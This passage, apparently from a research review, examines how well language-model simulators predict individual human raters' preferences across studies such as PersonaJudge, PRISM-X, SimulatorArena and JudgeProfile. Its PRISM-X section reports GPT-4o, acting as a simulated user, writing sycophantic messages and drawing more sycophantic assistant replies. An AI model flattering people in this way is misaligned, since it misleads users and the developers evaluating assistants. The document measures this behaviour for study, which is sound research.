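The balanced demonstrations may partly explain why the average simulator does so poorly here. This is an inference from the design, and the researchers didn't test it. Suppose one rater answers neutral 70% of the time and another 10%. With eight demonstrations, the first-question prompts for both raters contain four neutral judgments and four preferences. The prompts therefore don't show how often each rater answers neutral, which is the kind of information the own-majority baseline uses.

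For example, suppose a new pair has features that are twice as common among a rater's neutral judgments as among their preferences. If the rater answers neutral half the time, the chance of a neutral judgment is 67%. For the rater who answers neutral 70% of the time, the odds are 2 × 70 to 30, which gives 82%. For the rater who answers neutral 10% of the time, the odds are 2 × 10 to 90, which gives 18%. A simulator that assumed the balanced examples reflected how often each rater answers neutral would predict neutral for both of these raters, and would usually be wrong about the second.

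Balancing the examples is useful because eight random judgments by a usually neutral rater might include only one or two preferences, and a model could simply copy the most common label. It might be better to keep the examples balanced and also state in the prompt how often the rater used each label in the full pool of 40. He et al. don't report trying this. If it worked, the failure to beat the own-majority baseline would be due to the prompt rather than a limit on what past judgments can reveal.

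### When a rater disagrees with the group

He and colleagues also compared the simulated raters with an "oracle consensus", which predicts the label that most of an item's three raters gave. On items where at least two of the three raters agreed, the oracle consensus matched individual raters on 79.8% of harmlessness judgments and 76.7% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the simulated raters.

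Because the consensus includes the target rater's own label, the oracle's average score can't be lower than two thirds, even if the raters have little in common. When three raters split 2–1, the majority label matches two of them, and when they all agree, it matches all three.

A fairer comparison is with the label of one other rater, chosen at random. The oracle's scores imply that all three raters agreed on about 39% of the harmlessness items and 30% of the helpfulness items. When they split 2–1, two randomly chosen raters agree a third of the time. Another rater's label would therefore match the target's on about 60% of harmlessness judgments (0.39 + 0.61 / 3) and 53% of helpfulness judgments. These figures somewhat overstate agreement between raters because they leave out three-way splits. By this measure, the average simulator does worse than one other rater on harmlessness and about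 as well on helpfulness, but it has the practical advantage of not needing anyone to judge the new pair.

The researchers then looked at the judgments where a rater disagreed with the consensus, which made up 20.2% of harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of helpfulness judgments. The simulators predicted the rater's exact label in 36.7% of these harmlessness judgments and 36.0% of the helpfulness ones, while random guessing would get 33.3%. There were at most about 250 such judgments on harmlessness and 290 on helpfulness, so differences of about three points could easily be due to chance.

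The evidence is stronger that simulators can predict which way a rater departs from the consensus. When the simulator and the rater both departed from it, they chose the same label in 61.7% of cases on harmlessness and 63.2% on helpfulness. Only two labels remained in these cases, so a random choice would match half the time.

But even this might not require knowing the individual. For example, two raters might answer neutral while the third prefers A. If A is slightly better written, a model that only recognises good writing would also favour A. Testing a simulator built from another rater's demonstrations would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report that simulator's score on this measure.

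The finding that simulators depart from the consensus more often when the rater does has a similar problem. The difference was 11.7 points on harmlessness and 14.7 on helpfulness. Every departure by a rater comes from an item with a 2–1 split, whereas the comparison cases include items on which everyone agreed. Split items are probably harder to judge, so a model would depart from the consensus more often on them whichever rater it was simulating. A more informative test would use only split items and check whether the dissenting rater's simulator departs from the consensus more often than the simulators of the other two raters.

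### Tests on ordinary chatbot users

Other researchers have tested whether past choices predict new ones on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where people wrote their own prompts. These tests leave out ties. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM users with at least five comparisons each. It includes only prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste and pairs of responses on which several language-model judges disagreed.

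One version of their method shows the model only past choices. The model first tries to explain and predict some of a person's choices, and the method keeps the ones the model predicts correctly. The method then tests ten different sets of these examples on other choices by the same person and uses the set that predicts them best. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM and from 56.7% to 62.0% on Arena. Random guessing would score 50%.

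Model size mattered more here than in PersonaJudge. The 3-billion-parameter Llama gained nothing on PRISM and lost about a point on Arena, while the 8-billion-parameter one gained one or two points on each. Ryan and colleagues also varied the number of past choices from 2 to 15, using their full method with a written profile, and accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points per extra choice. Each larger number included only users with at least that many choices, so the people tested changed too. This makes the rise hard to compare with PersonaJudge, where accuracy levelled off after four.

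A later study, *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from past choices alone. It gave the judge one, three or five of a person's earlier choices from dialogues similar to the new one. With five, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy went from 55.9% to 56.2% on PRISM and from 64.2% to 64.1% on Arena. With only one, its accuracy on Arena fell by almost five points. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, showed much the same pattern.

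These studies' results may differ partly because Ryan and colleagues checked which examples worked, while the later team chose them by similarity. The later study also had a much stronger base judge. Without personal data, the same Llama model scored 64.2% on Arena, compared with 56.7% in the earlier study. Examples may help a poorly prompted judge understand the task, which could be mistaken for personalisation unless researchers also test the judge with a stranger's examples. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared the full SynthesizeMe method with their stronger base judge, the Llama judge gained up to 1.8 points on PRISM and practically nothing on Arena.

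Predictions also seem to be more accurate when the new dialogue resembles the earlier ones. Two methods that turn past choices into a written description of the person were 14 and 18 points less accurate when it didn't. Some of the dissimilar dialogues may have been harder to judge for other reasons, but it makes sense that a person's choices about recipes would help little in predicting how they want a chatbot to discuss abortion.

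### Fitting a separate preference for each person

A negative result from November 2026 comes from a method that doesn't use prompts. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, took a reward model that represents each reply as a list of 4,096 numbers. Their method learns how much weight to give each number, with one set of weights for everybody and an adjustment for each person:

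score for person u = e · (s + d_u)

Here e is the list of numbers for a reply, s is the shared set of weights and d_u is the person's adjustment. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If people's past choices reveal lasting differences in taste, including d_u should improve predictions of their later choices.

The researchers tested the method on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. On both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than those of another randomly chosen person. On Community Alignment, removing all the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while the shared weights were about three points more accurate than the original reward model.

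Eldagla and colleagues also tried to adapt the model to 60 new people using 5, 10, 25 or 50 of their past choices. This never did better than the shared weights, and with five choices it was 1.2 points worse. There was no gain even among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

The method can detect individual preferences if they are strong and simple enough. When the researchers artificially gave two groups of PRISM users opposite tastes, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. Real differences may be weaker, or they may depend on the topic in ways that a fixed set of weights can't express. The reward model is fairly small, at 8 billion parameters, and its numbers may not capture what people disagree about.

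These results do not necessarily contradict PersonaJudge, in which a rater's own demonstrations had an advantage of three or four points. Raters may differ most in how much better one reply has to be than the other before they state a preference. Eight examples could show this, but only if raters can choose neutral, which datasets of two-way choices don't allow. This explanation would also fit the finding that PersonaJudge's gains came from neutral answers, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

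### Do models use the choices in the examples?

Examples of a person's past judgments can improve a model's predictions even if the model makes little use of which reply the person chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples and leaving the text unchanged. After the swap, someone who had always chosen the shorter reply would appear to have always chosen the longer one. A model that had learned from the choices should therefore change many of its predictions.

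Wang and colleagues used reward models trained to read a person's past choices in the prompt. After the swap, 86% of the models' originally correct predictions stayed the same. The models still made some use of the examples, since accuracy during training on one dataset was about 49% without them and at least 97% with them. The researchers suggest that the models relied on easier clues, such as the person's earlier questions.

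PersonaJudge assigned dialogues at random, which rules out that shortcut, and its models had no special training for the task. The label swap would still be a useful test of PersonaJudge. If the swap hardly changed the predictions, the advantage of a rater's own demonstrations would have to come from the rater's spoken reasons or telemetry.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that choices are enough. It analyses a simplified language model and predicts that two-way choices alone won't let the model adapt to a kind of person absent from its training data. Results from experiments with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, matched this prediction. Models thousands of times larger may well behave differently.

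Results from other labelling tasks are mixed. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which one task was to predict each rater's labels across four datasets. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) entered an in-context learning method and concluded in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that it could predict individual raters' labels effectively.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They asked models to reproduce the labels four raters gave to pairs of sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from the other, and the raters' written explanations. They described the results as "limited and unstable" even when the prompt included 50 examples from the rater. The models were small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

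They also tested whether a classifier could identify which of the four raters had written a label and explanation, after reducing the influence of the sentences themselves. It was right 57% of the time from a single label and explanation, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. If judgments of AI replies are similar, eight demonstrations may be too few to show what is distinctive about a person. Current models could easily read all 40 judgments in a PersonaJudge rater's pool, but He and colleagues used at most eight.

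## Can a simulator get a population right while getting individuals wrong?

Yes, a simulator can reproduce a population's split by drawing answers at random in the right proportions, without knowing anything about the individuals. If 60% of people prefer reply X and the rest prefer Y, picking X at random 60% of the time matches only 52% of them on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Always picking X matches 60% of them, but predicts that everyone prefers X.

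A larger sample improves only the population estimate. With 2,000 random picks, the simulated share for X would usually fall within about two points of 60%, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the individual predictions would still be right 52% of the time. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the simulated raters share, such as a general liking for long replies.

### The simulated half of PRISM-X

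PRISM-X measured both kinds of fidelity on the same people. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues asked 530 returning PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four assistants without knowing which was which. All four were versions of Meta's open Llama models. One was an ordinary model, one had a description of the participant in its prompt, and two were fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, one on the pooled ratings and the other with an added component for each person.

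Each participant completed four trials, one for each of PRISM's three kinds of topic and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they sent the same opening message to all four assistants and talked to them side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the assistants and rated each conversation on a slider.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in place of each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their own values and their written instructions for how an AI should behave. There were two main conditions:

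- **Transcript condition:** GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the assistants.
- **Conversation condition:** GPT-4o received the topic instructions, held its own conversations with the four assistants and then ranked them. It took as many turns as the participant had.

After removing trials with technical errors, the researchers could compare human and simulated rankings in 1,855 trials from 497 people.

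To summarise the rankings for the whole population, they used a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Each assistant j has a positive number λ_j, called its worth, and

P(j ranked first) = λ_j / (sum of the worths of all the assistants)

The model then removes the winner and applies the same formula to the remaining assistants to find the probabilities for second place, and so on. With two assistants, the formula is Bradley–Terry with λ = e^r.

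The human rankings gave worths of 0.31 for the individually tuned assistant, 0.30 for the one tuned on pooled ratings, 0.22 for the ordinary one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The probability of this order is 0.31 × (0.30 / 0.69) × (0.22 / 0.39) ≈ 0.076. If all four were equally good, each order would have a probability of 1/24, or about 0.042. So even the most likely ranking should occur in only about one trial in 13, which leaves a lot of individual variation for a simulator to predict.

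### How well the population results matched

The worths from the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the conversation condition. The typical error in a worth was about 0.01. A developer choosing among these four assistants would have reached almost the same conclusion from the simulation as from the human study.

But these correlations rest on only four assistants, which fall into two clear groups. If a simulator gave both fine-tuned assistants a worth of 0.30 and the other two 0.20, its worths would correlate with the human ones at 0.95, even though it didn't rank the assistants within either group. The transcript condition reached a correlation of 0.99 even though it reversed the human order of the top two assistants.

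GPT-4o may have got the population ranking right mainly because its preferences match some general human ones. The fine-tuned assistants wrote longer replies, and GPT-4o favoured length about as much as the participants did. In the human data, the individually tuned assistant's odds of ranking first were 1.7 times the ordinary assistant's, but only 1.2 times after adjusting for length. A preference for longer replies could therefore reproduce much of the population result without any information about the 497 participants.

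### How well the individual results matched

The same simulated rankings were much less accurate for individuals:

| | Mean Kendall's tau | Top choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript condition | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Conversation condition | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Participants' ratings against their own rankings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| Human population ranking, used for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31–33% |

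The last row estimates what a predictor would score if it knew the average human ranking and nothing about individuals. The estimate is based on the paper's fitted models of the human rankings, and Kirk and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves. The conversation condition does no better than this predictor on the top choice and does worse on tau. A developer wouldn't have the human ranking in advance, so the predictor isn't a practical alternative to simulation. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-4o's own conversations revealed almost nothing about how participants differed.

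GPT-4o was clearly better at identifying the top choice when it had the transcript, but the profiles might not be the reason. If one assistant misunderstood a participant's question, any competent judge could predict from the transcript that the participant would rank it low. GPT-4o had a profile in every condition, so we can't tell from the results how much the profiles contributed.

In the conversation condition, GPT-4o couldn't see such mistakes, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. The topic alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because in another condition GPT-4o started from the participant's actual opening message and still got the top choice right only about 32% of the time.

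Self-consistency here measures whether people give the same answer when asked in two ways within one trial. Participants ranked the assistants and then rated them, and the researchers converted the ratings into a second ranking. Because participants could remember the ranking they had just given, self-consistency would probably be lower if they were retested days later. The simulators' shortfall may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, though a gap of almost 29 points on the top choice is unlikely to disappear.

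Kirk and colleagues describe their method as widely used but relatively naive, and not the limit of what simulation can achieve. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026, which might make better use of the same profiles and transcripts.

### Errors that don't average out

Some of GPT-4o's errors were the same for almost everyone it simulated, so adding more simulated raters wouldn't remove them. The most dramatic was position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. The order of the assistants was random, so each position should have received about 25% of the first places:

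| Position | Participants | Transcript condition | Conversation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-4o favored responses listed earlier, even though its prompt told it not to let the order affect its ranking. The order was random, so this bias didn't consistently favor any one assistant, and the population results could still be accurate. With a fixed order, the assistant listed first would have had a huge advantage. Random order doesn't fix the individual predictions, though, because a ranking that depends on position has little to do with the person. Having GPT-4o rank each set in several orders and averaging the results would show how much the bias reduces accuracy.

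When GPT-4o simulated users by holding the conversations itself, it also chose more uniform topics than the human participants did. It often discussed standard policy questions such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only the humans raised abortion, Israel–Palestine, British immigration and recent news that GPT-4o's training data didn't cover. In all four subject areas, simulated users' messages differed from one another much less than human users' messages did, and the distributions of these differences barely overlapped. The gap was largest for emotional wellbeing, where human conversations varied most.

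The simulated users were also far more agreeable than the participants. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement. The simulated users averaged 3.41. The participants averaged 1.18, and 90% of their conversations got the lowest possible score. The simulated users also treated the assistant more like a friend and often repeated details from their profiles word for word. Their messages scored 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for the participants' messages, although GPT-5.4's naturalness scores for simulated messages were less consistent than its other scores.

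This made the assistants' replies to simulated users more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated than their replies to people. With human users, a more sycophantic message tended to precede a more sycophantic reply, but with simulated users it tended to precede a less sycophantic one. A developer who used these simulations to check whether an assistant becomes more sycophantic over a long conversation could easily get the wrong answer, however many conversations they ran.

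### Three levels of agreement

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) measured how agreement changes as ratings are averaged over more conversations. In the study, 107 crowdworkers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to get help with a maths problem or to write a document, and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated those on the same scale.

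The researchers compared the human and simulated ratings for single conversations, for 27 groups and for the nine assistants. Each group combined one assistant with one level of maths difficulty or one type of document. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. These are the results for the profile that worked best on each task:

| Task | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
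|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Document writing | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The paper's main result, a correlation of at least 0.7 on both tasks, comes from the middle level. Even the modest figures for single conversations may be too high, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulator was meant to match.

For maths, agreement rises at each level, as expected when individual differences average out. If one assistant's ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 50 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.28. Even without profiles, a simulator that reasoned step by step reached an agreement of 0.97 on the nine assistants, but only 0.27 on single conversations.

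For document writing, agreement falls sharply at the last level. Yet Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, is 0.93 for the same nine assistants. Human raters gave seven assistants average scores between 8.45 and 8.82, while two small Microsoft models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. The simulator could identify the two clearly worse assistants, which is enough for a high Pearson correlation, but it couldn't put the seven good ones in the right order.

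Some of that order is probably due to chance, since each average comes from only 51 conversations. But developers usually want to compare assistants that are close in quality, so a high correlation that depends on one or two weak assistants doesn't help them much.

When two crowdworkers used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases and by more than one point in 41.9%. Their conversations also differed, so taste doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Dou and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to model users individually, which seems right for personalisation but less important for comparing the average quality of assistants.

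### Correcting a model with some human labels

If a model's ratings differ from human ones in a consistent way, a small set of human labels may be enough to correct them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical method for this called Bridge. It assumes that people and a base judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge's score is stretched and shifted:

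Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ × X

Z_human is the underlying human score for a reply or a comparison, and β is how strongly the judge's score responds to it. X is a feature such as length, and γ is how much more the judge favours that feature than people do. γ is negative if the judge favours it less. Each feature has its own γ.

Nobody can observe Z_human directly, so the method starts with the judge. It obtains the probability that the judge gives to each possible answer, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking the judge many times. It then converts these probabilities into a score, Z_judge, and fits a regression that predicts the available human labels from Z_judge and X. The regression estimates β and γ, along with the cutoffs between labels such as "prefer A", "tie" and "prefer B".

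Suppose there are no ties and the judge gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. The judge's score is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. Suppose also that β is 2 and γ for length is −0.5, both estimated from human labels, and that the human cutoff is zero. If B is one standard deviation longer than A, the estimated human score is (1.39 + 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.94, giving a 72% chance that a person prefers B. If B is one standard deviation shorter, the score is (1.39 − 0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.44 and the chance is 61%.

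Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on BigGen Bench, where people score single replies, and on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They used 20 to 320 human labels and corrected only β and the cutoffs, leaving out the features because their effects are hard to estimate from so few labels. On average, the corrected judges were more accurate than the original ones, and their probabilities were closer to how often people gave each answer. An ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities also helped. Bridge was clearly better than the regression on BigGen Bench, but its advantage was less clear on Chatbot Arena.

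With more labels, the method can also show where judges and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than people did for length and for creative or engaging writing, and more credit for bold text. The length result is surprising because researchers often try to correct model judges for favouring long replies. A judge can favour long replies but still favour them less than people do. Removing its preference for length would then make it less like a human rater. However, these are associations in existing data, and longer replies may differ in other ways that people like.

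A correction like this could remove a constant preference for the first of two replies, because the fitted cutoffs would offset it. It couldn't fix the simulated conversations in PRISM-X, because their topics and assistant replies differed from those in the real conversations.

Bridge also predicts the same judgment for everyone who compares the same replies, because Z_human depends on the prompt and the reply but not on the rater. In principle, one could fit the correction to a single person's labels if that person supplied enough of them, but the experiments didn't test this.

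### A judge's built-in priorities

A model's own tastes are one likely source of errors shared across simulated people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied these tastes in 21 base judges, using about 50,000 pairs of replies from 17 datasets. Each judge chose the better reply overall and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The aim was to learn whether judges disagree because they see different qualities in the replies or because they care about different ones.

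Judges seem to disagree about winners largely because they have different priorities. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and all attribute judgments that changed when the replies swapped places, so they probably overstate agreement in ordinary use. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

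To estimate each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts its overall choices from its attribute comparisons:

P(judge j prefers A) ≈ σ(b_j + w_j · d_j)

Here d_j lists which reply the judge rated higher on each attribute, w_j contains a weight for each attribute, and b_j is a constant. For example, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Weights estimated from two halves of the same judge's data agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only about 0.61. This suggests that each model has fairly consistent preferences that differ from those of other models. The weights summarise a judge's choices and don't necessarily describe how the model makes them.

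If these tastes persist when a model plays a particular person, hundreds of simulated raters built on the same model would share them. That would make the raters too similar, and switching to another model could change the population result. This is an inference, since the judges in JudgeProfile weren't simulating anyone.

The judges' priorities are fairly easy to adjust. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset, in which style made the labels unusually easy to predict, the average gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

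People who disagree about which response is better overall may still agree on how the responses compare on individual attributes. In a small study with seven human raters, comparisons between raters showed agreement 57.6% of the time on the overall winner and 92.8% of the time on individual attributes. The researchers chose the 21 cases and only two or three attributes for each, so the difference might be smaller for ordinary pairs of responses. If the pattern holds more widely, a simulator could use the same attribute comparisons for everyone and learn only each person's priorities.

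Cao and colleagues fitted their weights to whole datasets, so they didn't test personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues did and got a negative result, which is a reason for caution, although a few attributes with clear meanings might need less data from each person.

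## Do a rater's reasons help more than labels alone?

It is hard to work out someone's priorities from their choices alone, so an obvious step is to ask for their reasons. In PersonaJudge, adding spoken reasons to the demonstrations raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 points on helpfulness. But the reasons took about five times as long to collect as the labels, and they may not describe how the raters decided.

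### How the reasons reached the model

He and colleagues collected this reasoning after the judgments, so that talking wouldn't interfere with judging. Each rater watched a replay of their own actions on screen and explained aloud how they understood the conversation, what they thought of the replies, and why they chose their answer. They practised on ten items first. Explaining was tiring, so they could stop after any batch of ten and continue later.

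The researchers turned each recording into an ordered list of comments, each marked with the part it belonged to, and added the list to the demonstration. The model saw reasons only for past judgments, so a reason could help only if it also applied to other pairs. For example, "I don't like being lectured" might help the model predict the next judgment much more than "Reply A gets the date wrong" would.

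### How much accuracy improved

| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Labels and reasons | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| Own-majority baseline | about 0.50 | about 0.47 |

The gain from adding a rater's reasons to the labels is statistically significant only for helpfulness (p = 0.002). For harmlessness, adding reasons only brings the average simulator about level with the own-majority baseline.

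Reasons also made the improvement over the base judge more consistent. Each type of demonstration was tested with 16 combinations of model and number of examples. The paper's counts imply that the simulator with labels alone beat the same model's base judge in 13 of these on harmlessness and 11 on helpfulness. With reasons, it did so in 14 on harmlessness and all 16 on helpfulness.

The two tasks look more alike in the results for individual raters. Reasons raised accuracy for 16 of the 21 harmlessness raters and 18 of the 21 helpfulness raters. Accuracy fell from 0.559 to 0.375 for one harmlessness rater and rose from 0.377 to 0.577 for one helpfulness rater. Without these two raters, the average gains would be about 2.5 points for harmlessness and 2.7 for helpfulness. Dropping extreme cases after seeing them isn't a proper test, but it suggests that reasons help by a similar small amount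 on both tasks.

Some of the large swings may come from the choice of examples. The researchers drew examples separately for each condition, so the prompts with reasons usually contained different judgments from the prompts without them. Using the same judgments in both would better isolate the effect of the reasons.

### What else the raters' time could buy

Raters took an average of 56 seconds to judge harmlessness and 309 seconds to explain the judgment. For helpfulness, the averages were 57 and 275 seconds. Explaining eight judgments took 41 minutes for harmlessness, enough time for about 44 more labels, and 37 minutes for helpfulness, enough for about 38. A few long recordings raised the average explanation times. The medians were 281 seconds for harmlessness and 210 for helpfulness.

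A simulator with eight demonstrations per prompt also needs more than eight explained judgments, because the prompts for its two questions can share at most four demonstrations. Each rater therefore has to explain 12 to 16 different judgments per task, which takes roughly 55 to 80 minutes.

Using the time spent on reasons to collect extra labels instead probably wouldn't help more if the labels only go into the same kind of prompt, since average accuracy barely changed between four and eight demonstrations. But nobody knows whether it would stay flat with many more. He and colleagues didn't run the fair comparison, which is between eight explained judgments and the roughly 50 plain ones that take the same total time.

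Extra labels are more clearly useful for estimating how often someone answers neutral. For a rater who does so 44% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 18 percentage points with eight labels and 7 with 48. Extra labels also provide more data for fine-tuning and testing the simulator. A developer who only wants to know what a population prefers would do better to spend the time collecting labels from other people.

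He and colleagues think reasons are worth collecting where fidelity matters most, as in safety or fairness audits. The average gain seems small for such demanding uses. An auditor might still want the recordings, because they can show what people objected to even when they don't improve the predictions much.

### Reasons written by a model

Language models can write plausible reasons far more cheaply than people can. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to add reasons to datasets that contain only human ratings. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, receives the rating guidelines and an item, but not the human rating. It produces 16 separate reasoning traces, each ending in a rating. The method keeps the first trace whose rating matches the human one and drops the item if none does.

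The researchers used these traces in two ways. They fine-tuned a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to write a trace and then a rating. They also had a language model rewrite the rating guidelines for larger models. It summarised ten traces per score into step-by-step instructions, then used typical criticisms from 50 traces per score to write a fuller description of what each score means.

The tests covered eight rating tasks from five datasets of short stories, student essays, news summaries, Chinese-to-English translations and chatbot replies. These are the values of Kendall's tau between model and human ratings, using traces from DeepSeek-R1:

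| | Average of eight tasks | Helpfulness of chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, original | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| Small model, trained on ratings alone | 0.191 | 0.072 |
| Small model, trained on traces and ratings | 0.281 | 0.264 |
| Four larger models, original guidelines | 0.316 | 0.366 |
| Four larger models, rewritten guidelines | 0.361 | 0.390 |

Traces from GPT-OSS-120B gave almost the same average after fine-tuning, 0.280. But training on DeepSeek's traces lowered tau from 0.275 to 0.048 for ratings of how engaging a story was.

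The comparison with ratings alone probably overstates the value of the traces. The small model was already a reasoning model, and training on bare ratings trained it to answer without reasoning. The gap between 0.191 and 0.281 therefore combines what the model learned from the traces with the benefit of still being able to reason. Training on traces that weren't filtered using the human ratings would help separate the two effects.

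Rewriting the guidelines looks more practical, since the four larger models, all from 2025 (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1), did better than the fine-tuned small one even with the original guidelines. Which part of the guidelines mattered more varied by task. For the correctness of chatbot replies, new instructions alone raised tau from 0.354 to 0.374, while new score descriptions alone raised it only to 0.359. For the factual consistency of news summaries, the score descriptions mattered more.

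However, these experiments aimed to predict shared ratings. On three of the datasets, the researchers discarded items whose human scores varied widely, leaving 6,934 of 19,950 translations, and used the median score for each remaining item. The other two datasets already had a single combined score per item. The method therefore removes much of the disagreement that a simulator of individual raters needs to learn. Zhang, Gao and colleagues suggest inferring separate traces for each rater in future work.

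Even then, a trace that ends in the right label may not contain the person's reason. With five possible scores, a model that guessed at random would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts on 97% of items (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Real models guess much less randomly, but passing the filter is still weak evidence that the reasoning is right.

For example, suppose a rater prefers the short reply about the necklace because it sounds friendly. A model could reach the same choice by reasoning that the reply is concise, and the method would keep that trace. If the next pair has a long friendly reply and a short cold one, the trace would wrongly favor the short one. The researchers also propose asking the rater to pick the closest of several traces, which would catch some of these errors and take less of the rater's time than a five-minute recording.

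### Training with explanations

Explanations can also help to train the assistant itself. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added them to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Their version also trains the assistant to explain why the preferred reply won:

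loss = −log σ(β × m) − γ × log P(explanation | prompt, preferred reply, rejected reply)

Here m measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, β scales m, and γ sets the weight of the explanation. With γ = 0, the formula is ordinary DPO.

Language models wrote the explanations because human ones cost too much, so the experiments can't show how useful people's own reasons are. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o preferred its replies to the starting model's 60% of the time, while 3,000 pairs were enough with explanations. Part of the advantage may come from brevity, since the replies from ordinary DPO were more than five times as long on this dataset.

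The content of the explanations mattered a great deal. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each described the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. A model trained on explanations with the opposite meaning won 10%. These tests show that bad explanations can ruin training, but they don't measure how much good ones help.

The model learned faster from general explanations, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and directness, than from detailed ones about a particular reply. If this is also true of simulated raters, the most useful remarks in a five-minute recording may be the few that apply to many pairs.

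The paper also offers a theoretical argument for explanations. It compares upper bounds on the generalisation error, the gap between a model's error on its training examples and on new ones. For n examples, the bounds are

- with explanations: √((2c² / n) × (I(θ; Z) + δ + η))
- without explanations: √((2c² / n) × (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)))

Z is the preference, S is the prompt with its two replies, θ is the trained model and c is a constant. I(θ; Z) measures how much the model's weights depend on the preferences in its training data, and I(θ; S | Z) measures how much they also depend on details of the text. η is an upper limit on the irrelevant content in the explanations, and δ is an upper limit on what the model still learns from the text beyond the explanations and preferences. If δ + η is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), the bound is lower with explanations than without them. If the sum in the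 brackets were halved, half as many examples would give the same bound.

This argument doesn't transfer directly to simulated raters, because it depends on the model having an explanation of the preference it is predicting. A simulator has to predict a judgment that nobody has explained yet.

### Can people report their reasons?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people know why they make their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a choice by picking a plausible cause, and they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

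In their best-known study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

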